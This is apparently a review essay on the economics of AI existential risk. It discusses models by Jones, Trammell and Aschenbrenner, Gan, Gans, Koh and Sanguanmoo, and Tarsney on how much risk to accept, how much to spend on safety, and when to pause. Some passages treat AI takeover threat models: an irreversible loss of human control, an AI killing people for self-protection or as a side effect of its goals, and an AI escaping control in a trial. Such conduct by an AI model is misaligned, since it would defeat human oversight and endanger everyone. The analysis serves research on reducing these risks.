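Here m is the annual death rate, g is annual growth, and 0.01 is the discount rate after allowing for births. Without AI, growth is 2 percent and the death rate is 1 percent, so welfare is 350 − 25 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10 percent, welfare is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. The two sides are equal when the risk δ is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, welfare rises to 458 and the acceptable risk rises to 29 percent.

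| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | The same, with the death rate halved | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% |

In slides from August 2025, Jones puts the acceptable risk of extinction at 33 percent with logarithmic utility, "2% or less" with a risk aversion of 2 or 3, and 25 percent if AI halves mortality. The "2% or less" fits a risk aversion of 3 but not 2. The 33 percent comes from a simpler version of the model, in which each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. People with logarithmic utility would use it for 40 years, until they were 55 times as rich. If the annual risk were 2 percent, they would not use it at all, so the 33 percent depends on the assumed annual risk, which Jones calls "completely made up".

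Lower mortality matters so much in the model because a death from cancer counts the same as a death in an AI catastrophe. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, which is a strong assumption. The model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree and would therefore accept less risk.

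The model also implies that someone on a low income would accept more risk than a rich American would, because they gain more from growth. No single cutoff can therefore represent everyone whose life is at stake.

The choice is also artificial because a society can make AI safer before using it. The forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds this option to the model, along with ordinary growth when AI is switched off. In one case, adding only ordinary growth shortens the optimal period of AI use from 37 years to 15.

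### From the value of a life to a share of GDP

The second paper assumes that AI will arrive anyway. It starts from the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use about $10 million when they set safety rules.

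At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the annual US GDP per person of $85,000. Spread over twenty years, this is $5,000 a year, which Jones rounds to 5 percent of GDP. That is the most it would be worth paying to remove the entire risk, and removing only a tenth of the risk would be worth a tenth as much.

Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by limiting their economic activity. In an earlier paper, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow found that society would have been willing to pay 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic's deaths, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44 percent.

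The pandemic shows that societies will bear large costs to avoid deaths, but it is only a rough guide to how much to spend on AI risk. People could see the deaths and knew that staying at home would protect them, whereas both the danger and the remedy are much less clear for AI. Jones also says there is little sense that 4 percent was the right amount.

### The spending model

In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for about ten years. At the end of that time, AI either kills everyone or does not. They choose the spending that maximises

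utility of consumption now + (1 − extinction risk) × discounted value of the rest of their lives

The risk falls as they spend more:

extinction risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^z]

In this formula, z is total spending measured in years of GDP. The other inputs are:

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| δ₀: extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| φ: share of the risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
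| ξ: share of that removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

In Jones's baseline case, spending a full year's GDP would lower extinction risk from 1 to 0.75 percent, and spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625 percent. Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67 percent. Halving the initial risk lowers the best share to 8.3 percent, and doubling it raises the share to 23.2 percent. Changing any other single input in his examples leaves the share above 5 percent. Giving some weight to future generations raises the share to 29.5 percent.

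Jones then ran the model 10 million times, drawing the inputs at random from the ranges in the table. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. From this he concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is usually justified, even if future generations are given no weight.

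### A problem with the units

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with its inputs. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person at today's income. It would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million.

The March 2025 draft appears to measure spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of income, which would make the value of life ten times too high relative to spending. The August slides repeat the results. With consistent units, the best level of spending at the baseline extinction risk of 1 percent is zero, and 15.8 percent is best if the risk is 10 percent. By a rough calculation, only about 15 percent of the simulations would then justify any spending. About half would justify some if the range for the risk extended to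 10 percent.

The next table shows the best annual spending with consistent units and the other inputs at their baseline values:

| Extinction risk over ten years | A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | It removes 50% | It removes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 3.7% of GDP |
| 5% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 15.8% | 12.5% |

The case for spending several percent of GDP therefore holds if the risk is about 5 percent and spending is moderately effective, but not if the risk is 1 percent. Effectiveness matters mainly for whether to spend at all. At a risk of 5 percent, raising effectiveness from 20 to 50 percent increases the best share of GDP to spend from zero to 8.3 percent. Raising it further to 80 percent hardly changes that share, because less money is then needed to achieve the same reduction in risk.

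Today's small safety budgets may be worthwhile even where the table shows zero. The model assumes that the first billion dollars achieves barely more per dollar than the next hundred billion, but a field that has had little money may still have cheap and valuable work to do.

Jones also gives a rule of thumb that allows for this. The total worth spending per person is roughly the risk, times the value of a life, times the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. He thinks that last number is plausibly at least 0.01. Using 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a value of $10 million per life, the total is 0.01 × $10 million × 0.01, or $1,000 a person. Spread over ten years, this comes to about $34 billion a year for the United States, or 0.1 percent of GDP. His own version gives 1.8 percent, apparently because of the same mismatch.

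### Where the risk and effectiveness figures come from

The risk figures are opinions. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a set of slides by Lashkari, an economist at the New York Fed, lists concerns about such surveys, including overconfidence, the wording of questions and the views of the organisation that ran this one. The survey also counted permanent disempowerment along with extinction, and none of its questions covered only the next ten years, so its 5 percent measures a different risk from the 5 percent in the table above.

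Forecasters also disagree. In the adversarial collaboration described earlier, the worried group's median forecast was more than 150 times the sceptics'. If the table used the sceptics' median, it would show zero in every column.

Even so, there is more evidence about the risk than about how spending affects it. Jones chose the 50 percent baselines without any data on safety programmes, and the ranges in his simulations cover almost every possible value. In his May 2026 slides, he describes the simple value-of-life calculation as incomplete because it ignores effectiveness. A reader of the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (a thousandfold) raised the same problem, and pointed out that many people working on AI risk believe others in the field are making it worse. If they are right about some programmes, those programmes have negative effectiveness, which Jones's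 model does not allow.

Effectiveness is therefore the unknown that matters most. The model multiplies risk by effectiveness, so the same proportional error in either has the same effect on whether the first dollar is worth spending. But researchers have asked experts about the risk many times and have hardly begun to measure effectiveness.

Lashkari adds that a government might be averse to ambiguity, giving extra weight to the worst probability of extinction it considers plausible. It would then spend more when experts disagreed more. But it would also have to consider the worst plausible estimate of how effective its spending would be, which could lead it to spend nothing.

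### Whether extinction is worth the sum of its deaths

The $10 million figure comes from small risks to individuals. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk but doubts that the figure describes what people will pay to avoid extinction. Chevalier tests this with asteroids, which could also kill everyone. By her estimates, the US spent about $3 billion on a programme that halved a risk of 2.4 in a million a year. Over ten years, that reduction saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation (340 million × 0.000012), at roughly $0.75 million each.

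That estimate counts an asteroid that destroys one city as if it killed everyone in the country. Counting only asteroids large enough to threaten civilisation raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, which is still far below $10 million.

The low spending may mean that people value preventing extinction less than preventing the same number of individual deaths. It may equally mean that governments neglect unlikely disasters, which would support Jones's view that they spend too little. A 2023 survey found that only 9 percent of US adults opposed asteroid defence, which suggests that voter opposition did not keep spending low.

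Chevalier also points out that a country pays the full cost of preventing extinction while the whole world shares the benefit. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for others to pay. If the US slowed its AI development instead, other countries might respond by taking more risk.

### Gans's objections

Gans, who heard Jones present the paper at the 2025 Stanford conference, argues that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development drastically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable. He also finds that value reassuring. People would have no reason to threaten something so useful, so a superintelligence would have no reason to kill them to protect itself, as they fear it would. Gans thinks malicious people who use AI to do harm are the more urgent danger.

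In a later interview with Gilson (2026), Jones describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company keeps racing because it would be no safer if it alone slowed down. The high value of AI to each company explains why none slows down, but it does not show that the race benefits society. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research and making international agreements like those on nuclear weapons, though he concedes that AI may be harder to contain.

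Gans's argument about motives covers only one route to extinction. Jones also worries about an AI that wipes people out without malice, as a side effect of pursuing something else, and being useful to people does not protect against that. Gans and Jones largely agree on malicious use, which is the first of the two dangers Jones lists. The risk of malicious use also weakens Gans's claim that only a slowdown would help, because developers can spend money on blocking dangerous requests, and governments on detecting new viruses, without slowing AI down.

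### What funders spend now

Philanthropic spending on AI safety has grown quickly from a small base. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a New York Times article from 2025, cites an estimate of just over $100 million worldwide in 2024. The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026.

These totals are rough. Some grants are counted twice, and the $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, is for catastrophic risks in general. They also leave out both AI companies' spending on their own safety research and most government money, such as the £27 million that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners have gathered for alignment research.

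| Annual amount | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Philanthropic spending on AI safety, 2026 (expected) | about $1.85 billion |
| The rule of thumb above, at a 1% risk | about $34 billion |
| What Jones calls easy to justify | $100 billion |
| US private investment in AI, 2025 | $286 billion |
| Jones's 1 percent of US GDP | $310 billion |

The investment figure is from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Spending one percent of GDP would have a precedent, since Lashkari puts US spending on climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 percent. But the AI safety field has too few researchers and organisations to spend $310 billion well next year.

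Future funding is also less secure than its growth suggests. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, much of it will come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, so a fall in AI companies' value would shrink safety budgets even if the danger stayed the same.

### Acting before the long-run effects are clear

A government can make much of this decision without a growth forecast. When risk aversion is 2, replacing 10 percent growth with infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent. In the spending model, faster growth matters mainly because it could make the lives at stake more valuable. The main results also count only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future.

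At $10 million a life, and counting only Americans, spending $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least one in 3.4 million. Raising the 2026 total tenfold would cost nearly $17 billion more, so it would have to lower the chance by about one in 200,000 to be worthwhile. If the risk is 1 percent, that is one two-thousandth of the risk. At the value of life implied by Chevalier's asteroid estimate, the spending would have to remove about 1/150 of the risk.

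Passing this test would show only that safety work is worth more than the private consumption it displaces, not that it is a better use of money than preventing pandemics or poverty. The result depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, which a better forecast of GDP in 2050 would not reveal. A government that is unsure could start with programmes whose effects it can measure, such as safeguards against people who try to use AI to design a virus. Independent testers could record how often determined users get past each safeguard and how much each improvement costs. Translating those results into a change in extinction risk would still take judgement, but they would provide evidence about the effect of spending, which Jones had to assume.

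## Whether slower growth makes extinction less likely

Gans's view that only a drastic slowdown could reduce the risk from superintelligent AI assumes that slowing down would help. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) dispute this for technology as a whole. They argue that the growth rate with the lowest risk of existential catastrophe is typically above zero and may easily be high, and that below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer.

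Whether slower growth makes extinction less likely depends on where the danger comes from. State risk lasts as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals are an example, because every year with them brings another chance of war. Transition risk comes from taking a new step, such as switching on an AI whose behaviour nobody can predict, and ends once the step is complete. Slower growth prolongs state risk, but reduces transition risk only if hurried steps are more dangerous or some steps never happen.

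### Time spent in danger

Suppose the world has to pass through a dangerous stage that lasts 50 years, with a hazard rate of 0.4 percent a year. The yearly hazards add up to 0.2, so the chance of survival is e^(−0.2), or 82 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is 18 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years, the hazards add up to 0.1, and the chance of catastrophe is 9.5 percent. If technology stops advancing during the stage, the danger never ends, so the chance of catastrophe reaches 86 percent after 500 years and keeps rising.

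Speed helps even if the next stage is more dangerous than the present one. Suppose 50 years at 0.1 percent come before the 50 years at 0.4 percent, and the world is safe afterwards:

| | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe in the next 50 years | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| Chance of catastrophe ever | 22.1% | 11.8% |

Over the first 50 years, the faster path is more than twice as dangerous, although it nearly halves the danger in the long run. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology down. This reverses the usual view, in which the people who care most about the distant future want to slow down.

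The result depends on two conditions. First, the yearly risk of catastrophe must eventually fall fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite. Otherwise a catastrophe is certain, and a temporary burst of growth changes only when it happens. Second, all technologies must speed up together, so that vaccines arrive sooner along with engineered viruses.

### Why risk may rise and then fall with wealth

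Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue on economic grounds that the danger should fall, because richer people will give up a larger share of their consumption for safety. With a risk aversion of 1.5, someone who becomes twice as rich loses 29 percent less well-being from giving up 1 percent of their consumption. The future that a catastrophe would destroy is also worth more to them.

In the December 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the hazard rate as

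hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume if they gave up nothing for safety, and x is the share of this that they do consume. The rest is spent on safety measures or lost to bans on dangerous products. A planner chooses x to maximise people's well-being, discounting the future at an ordinary rate. At first people are too poor to give up anything, so the hazard rises with technology. Later x falls, and eventually the hazard falls too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar rise and fall that economists have described for pollution.

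In their simulation, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and peaks about 25 years from now. The chance that humanity survives is roughly 65 percent. Although the model favours growth, a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

Reducing the risk also requires giving up a lot of consumption. With the simulation's values (α = 1, β = 2, a risk aversion of 1.5 and technology growth of 2 percent a year), long-run consumption grows by only 0.8 percent a year because safety takes up the rest, and the hazard still falls by just 0.4 percent a year. With the other values unchanged, a society whose technology advanced by a constant amount each year, instead of a constant percentage, would get rich too slowly to avoid extinction.

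Survival in the model is possible only if risk aversion is above 1. With logarithmic utility, the hazard falls so slowly that a catastrophe is still certain. Spending all additional income on safety must also be able to reduce the hazard, which requires β to exceed α. Getting richer does not help if a new technology is so dangerous that no affordable precaution is enough.

### The safest speed

Transition risk comes from each step the world takes to develop a technology. If the world must take 50 steps, each with a hazard of 0.4 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 18 percent whether the steps take 50 years or 25. But taking them faster may make each one more dangerous, for example because safety teams can check only a few new systems at a time. If doubling the pace quadruples the yearly hazard, the total hazard doubles and the chance of catastrophe rises to 33 percent.

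Most technologies probably bring both kinds of risk. The table below compares two worlds that each have a hazard of 0.4 percent a year today and 50 years of danger ahead at today's pace. In one, 0.32 percentage points of the yearly hazard are state risk and 0.08 are transition risk, and in the other the shares are reversed. Doubling the pace quadruples the yearly transition hazard in both.

| Speed compared with today | Chance of catastrophe, mostly state risk | Chance of catastrophe, mostly transition risk |
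|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 48% | 18% |
| Half | 29% | 15% |
| The same | 18% | 18% |
| Double | 15% | 29% |
| Four times | 18% | 48% |

The safest speed is twice today's in the first world and half today's in the second. A government that knew only the current hazard rate, however precisely, could not tell whether to speed up or slow down.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach the same general conclusion in the December 2025 version, which 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experimentation, the safest growth rate may be finite, but it remains positive as long as there is any state risk. That rate could still be far below today's. Stopping for good would avoid the later steps, but it is safe only if existing technology poses no state risk.

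Good policy can make faster progress safer. In the 2024 version of the model, faster progress gives the planner a reason to spend more on safety, and some measures, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, protect against many experiments at once, whereas every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Without a policy response, a brief acceleration raises transition risk if the hazard rises in proportion to the pace of progress raised to a power above 1. Once society is spending on safety, that threshold rises to 5 with the simulation's values. But in the simulation this spending begins only about 25 years from now, so the threshold today would still be 1.

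### Speeding up AI alone

Some readers have taken the paper as a case for faster AI. *AI acceleration*, an article in the Faster, Please! newsletter, explains the paper's argument and concludes that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all".

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model speeds up all technologies equally, so it doesn't support conclusions about speeding up or slowing down particular ones. They write that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may well reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. They also say their results are no argument against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth makes the world safer largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

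Speeding up one dangerous technology can easily increase the risk of catastrophe. Suppose an advanced AI carries a 0.4 percent chance of catastrophe each year until governments have effective safeguards, and that they will have these in 2050 regardless of when the AI arrives. The total chance of catastrophe is then 3.9 percent if the AI arrives in 2040 and 7.7 percent if it arrives in 2030. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more extreme example, in which safety policy improves on a fixed schedule and faster technological growth makes an otherwise avoidable catastrophe certain.

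AI might be an exception if it also sped up the safeguards. An AI that does research could help develop vaccines and better ways to control AI itself. This would reduce the risk only if the help with defence came early enough, and the same research ability could also help an attacker.

The model also assumes competent policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that slower growth could be safer if governments fail badly enough for long enough. They cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that current policy on existential risk is far from optimal, so such a failure is quite possible.

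A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of the paper's first version, argued that policy might keep failing because fear of being conquered can lead countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. This is a serious objection for AI, where companies and governments fear falling behind. In the later model, a single planner with no rivals makes every decision, so the model cannot show how much such competition matters.

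According to *Summary*, a forum post about David Thorstad's work, the philosopher objected that the 2020 version linked risk to consumption, although the growth of technology plausibly drives the worst risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their current model is robust to this criticism, since its hazard depends directly on technology and would keep rising if people gave up nothing for safety. Another early critique, *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, concerned what would happen if risk depended on the rate of technological change, which the later versions address by analysing transition risk. These changes answer the technical objections, but the fall in risk still depends on societies buying the safety they can afford.

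### When waiting teaches something

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner knows how dangerous each technology is, whereas real governments may learn more by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models an economy whose sectors can switch, one by one, to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back.

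In one model, people learn how dangerous a new technology is just from time passing without a disaster. Suppose they start with a 30 percent belief that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology would cause a disaster at a rate of 10 percent a year. After ten years without one, their belief falls to 14 percent, and after twenty to about 5 percent. In the model, it is therefore best to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where it could do the least damage and speeding up once a disaster looks unlikely.

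When a technology improves faster, it can be better to adopt it more slowly, because the damage it can do grows with its abilities. If people discount the future at 5 percent a year, permanent damage that starts at 1 unit a year and grows 3 percent a year has a present value of 50 units. At 4 percent growth, the present value is 100 units. The loss from waiting one more year does not double in the same way. This effect takes time to dominate, because at first faster improvement also makes the new technology more attractive.

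Companies adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman find that taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If that is impractical, a government could ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

Their model measures damage in lost output, so it fits disinformation, mass unemployment or cyberattacks much better than extinction. They acknowledge that existential risk may need different treatment. Because none of the damage would be reversible, extinction would presumably strengthen the case for caution, but only if waiting reveals the danger.

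### When only use reveals the harm

Society may learn nothing by waiting if problems appear only when people use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) therefore assumes that the chance of discovering a harm is proportional to how widely people adopt AI.

Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two equally important periods, but also causes damage of 3 per period if AI is harmful. With a 40 percent chance of harm, full adoption loses an average of 0.2 in the first period (1 − 0.4 × 3), but it also reveals whether AI is harmful. If society can withdraw a harmful AI, it has a 60 percent chance of gaining 1 in the second period, so the expected total is +0.4 and adoption is worthwhile. If it cannot withdraw the AI, full adoption loses an average of 0.2 in each period.

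The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period, calculated from Gans's model:

| Chance that AI is harmful | If society can reverse adoption | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 58% |
| 40% | 100% | 0% |
| 60% | 0% | 0% |

Gans mainly has in mind job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, from which a society can recover. Nobody can learn from extinction after it happens, so using AI teaches people about that danger only if smaller failures come first, such as an AI that escapes control in a limited trial and does damage that people can contain. In that case, small trials could be worth running even if full adoption would be reckless.

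### Speed limits

Governments probably learn about a technology both from scaling it up and from waiting, and AI companies often know more than governments do. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a company that learns in both ways. The company may care less than the public about harm, or gain more from success. In the model, the technology is either good or bad, and nobody can undo an increase in scale.

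They find that the best policy is a speed limit that changes as evidence arrives. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if it were in control, and forbids the company from going further. No other policy in their model, including a tax, offers a better guaranteed minimum when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or what it wants. If the company chooses to go slower than the limit, it has a reason to be cautious that applies even more strongly to the public. If the number of possible technology levels is finite, the speed limit is also the only policy with this guaranteed minimum that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later.

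The theorem does not show how high the limit should be. That depends on how likely the regulator thinks harm is and how much it expects to learn from waiting. The regulator must also be able to observe how far a company has scaled up, which may be harder for research inside a laboratory than for products on sale.

### Pauses for safety research

A pause can also give researchers time to make the technology safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, improving AI and researching safety. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Half of the hazard comes from having a dangerous model in operation (state risk) and half from building a stronger one (transition risk).

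Gan's main scenario follows judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In it, an AI that fully automates software engineering leads within 18 months to one that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during the transition. Under one policy, the company uses all its computing power for safety research for a year, then follows its original development schedule with a one-year delay. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs one-eighth of the total instead of half, leaving the rest available for safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, while customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

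The result depends heavily on how productive safety research is. In the main scenario, each month of safety research at the usual level reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent. Gan chose this figure to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that a safety regime could reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent, and says that the scenario's numbers are not estimates. The 8 percent chance of catastrophe applies when research is only 69 percent as productive as in the main scenario, the lowest level at which this policy keeps the hazard below about 5 percent a month. If research were less than 57 percent as productive, no policy could keep the hazard below that limit without a delay of more than a year.

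More useful than the 8 percent is Gan's condition for when a short pause reduces the risk:

benefit of a month's pause = share of later hazard that the month's safety research removes × hazard still ahead − hazard from existing models during that month

At the start of the scenario the benefit of a pause is large, at 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. The hazard still ahead, 1.386, can exceed 1 because it is a sum of monthly hazards, not a probability. From about month 16 the benefit is negative, because by then keeping the existing model in operation during a pause adds more risk than the safety research removes. A pause would also increase the risk if safety research achieved nothing.

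Gan reaches a different conclusion from Trammell and Aschenbrenner mainly because safety has different sources in their models. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, safety comes from wealth and better technology, so slower growth delays it. In Gan's model, computing power and safety research keep growing while a company pauses its work on stronger AI. A pause confined to the most dangerous AI work would be a much better way to reduce extinction risk than a recession that cut all research budgets.

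### Facts that would settle the sign of the effect

Whether slowing AI makes extinction more or less likely depends on questions that a forecast of GDP growth cannot answer:

| Question | Answer that favours speed | Answer that favours delay |
|---|---|---|
| Where does most of the danger come from? | Technology that already exists | AI that nobody has built yet |
| How does the hazard change with the pace? | Less than proportionally | More than proportionally |
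| What makes AI safer? | Wealth and more advanced AI | Research and laws that need time |
| How do people discover harms? | Through use that they can reverse | Through tests before release |
| What do rivals do during a pause? | They take the lead with less care | They pause as well |

Even if the risk of extinction this century is high, most of it may come from technology that does not exist yet. The current hazard, which a pause would prolong, could be much smaller.

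Gan's condition can be used to estimate roughly how much a pause must reduce AI risk to make extinction less likely. Suppose that future AI carries a 5 percent risk of extinction, that today's AI adds almost none, and that all other technologies carry a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the figure in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. Suppose also that advanced AI would end those other dangers, which is the assumption most favourable to speed. Delaying it by a month then adds about 0.008 percentage points of risk from other sources. The delay makes survival more likely if a month of safety work removes more than one six-hundredth of the risk from AI. If AI's total risk were only 0.1 percent, the month's work would have to remove about 8 percent of it, roughly the rate that Gan assumes.

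This calculation leaves out rivals. If one company pauses and a less careful one takes the lead, the pause could raise the risk of extinction even if the first company's safety research goes well. Before relying on a rival's promise to pause, governments would need to know whether they could detect its large training runs.

AI companies could begin to measure how productive safety research is by developing safeguards on one model, applying them unchanged to its successors, and recording how often they fail on each one. If the safeguards keep working, an early pause protects against all later models. If they fail on each new model, a later pause may be better. In a version of Gan's scenario where, as AI improves, half of safety knowledge becomes obsolete and safety research becomes three times as productive, the best time to begin a year's pause moves from the start of the 18 months to the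 ninth month.

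## How long an early effect lasts

Most forecasts of growth and jobs stop at 2030 or 2050. They matter for later centuries only if some of the change persists.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney models how much it matters how long an effect lasts. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions might affect the far future. One objection is that nobody can predict such effects. Tarsney tests one version of this objection, that few differences made today will last.

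### Dividing the benefit by the cancelling rate

Tarsney considers actions meant to move the world into a better state that then lasts, such as a more democratic constitution or the survival of humanity. The expected benefit depends on three quantities:

- p, the increase in the chance that the world is in the better state
- v, how much better that state is each year
- r, the cancelling rate, or the yearly rate of events after which it no longer matters whether the action succeeded

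An early effect can disappear in two ways. The better state it produced may end, as when a coup overthrows a constitution. Or the world might have reached that state later without the early action, as when other reformers would have written the same constitution. Preventing human extinction could stop making a difference if humans went extinct later, or if another intelligent species would have evolved to take their place.

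If the cancelling rate is constant, the difference has a chance of e^(−rt) of lasting t years. Adding up all future years gives

expected benefit = p × v ÷ r

A success therefore brings 100 years of benefit on average if the cancelling rate is 1 percent a year, and 10,000 years if it is 0.01 percent.

How long the benefit lasts could matter more to the foundation choosing between Programmes A and B than the probability of transformation. Suppose the 10 units that A yields under transformative AI are one unit a year for ten years. If the benefit instead had no fixed end, but a 1 percent chance each year of being cancelled, A would yield 100 units on average. The foundation should then choose A if the probability of transformation is above about 3 percent, rather than above one third, unless B's benefits also last.

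Uncertainty about the cancelling rate also raises the expected benefit. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent, a success is worth 5,050 years on average. Using the average rate of about 0.5 percent would give only 198 years.

### Staying on Earth or settling space

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is a health programme in poor countries, which would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is to reduce the risk of extinction, and Tarsney counts only the benefits that come more than 1,000 years from now.

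Tarsney's guess for the effect on that risk is deliberately low. It assumes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by at least one percentage point if it devoted all its work over that time to survival. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so p is 2 in 100 trillion.

In the simpler version of the model, humanity stays on Earth, with 6 billion years of healthy life lived each year, for at most 500 million years. In the full version, it starts to settle other stars in a thousand years and spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. Each star supports 300 million people on average. The table gives the benefit of reducing extinction risk as a multiple of the health programme's:

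| Cancelling rate per year | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles space |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.1% | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.01% | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.001% | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.012 | 47 million |

The two options are equally good at a cancelling rate of 0.0135 percent a year with space settlement, but only at about 0.000001 percent without it. Space settlement makes the result more sensitive to the cancelling rate because the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. If the rate is ten times lower, the difference lasts ten times as long and reaches a thousand times as many stars, so the benefit can be 10,000 times as large.

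Less pessimistic inputs also make a large difference. If $1 million lowered the risk of extinction by one in 10 billion, and the solar system eventually held a hundred times as much well-being as today, reducing the risk would be better at any cancelling rate below about 0.6 percent, even without space settlement.

### Small chances of vast outcomes

Because nobody knows the cancelling rate, Tarsney thinks a funder should weight the rows of the table by their probability instead of choosing one. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles space and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the cancelling rate is 0.0001 percent. Reducing extinction risk is then worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme.

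But almost all of that value comes from a future that has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, and even then the $1 million has to make the difference between survival and extinction. The probability of both is 2 in 100 quintillion. Tarsney calls relying on such small chances "fanaticism" and thinks it is reasonable to worry about this, though philosophers have not agreed on a rule for when to ignore such chances.

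More exotic futures make the problem worse. In one, computers around each star run 10^25 happy simulated minds. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of that future would make reducing extinction risk worth over 1,000 times as much as the health programme. One reviewer of the paper thought the chance might be as low as 10^−1000. Tarsney considers that overconfident, but no data could show who is right.

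The case depends much less on tiny chances with more favourable inputs. Tarsney cites a rough estimate which implies that $1 million could reduce extinction risk by one in 10 million. A funder who accepts that figure, and thinks space settlement and a very low cancelling rate are each more likely than not, does not have to rely on one-in-a-quintillion chances. Evidence about what safety programmes achieve would therefore improve the estimate and show how far it depends on fanaticism.

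A civilisation may also last without staying good. If its politics and values drifted between good and terrible, saving it could have little expected value however long it lasted. Tarsney doubts that the good and bad would cancel out almost exactly, but thinks the possibility deserves study.

### What history shows about persistence

Tarsney thinks the chance that a later event cancels an early effect on human survival is below 1 percent a year. The most pessimistic academic estimate he found, a 50 percent chance that humanity does not survive the century, implies a rate of about 0.7 percent a year. The rate is probably higher for effects on laws and values, because later generations can undo a reform, or could have introduced it themselves if it had not already been made.

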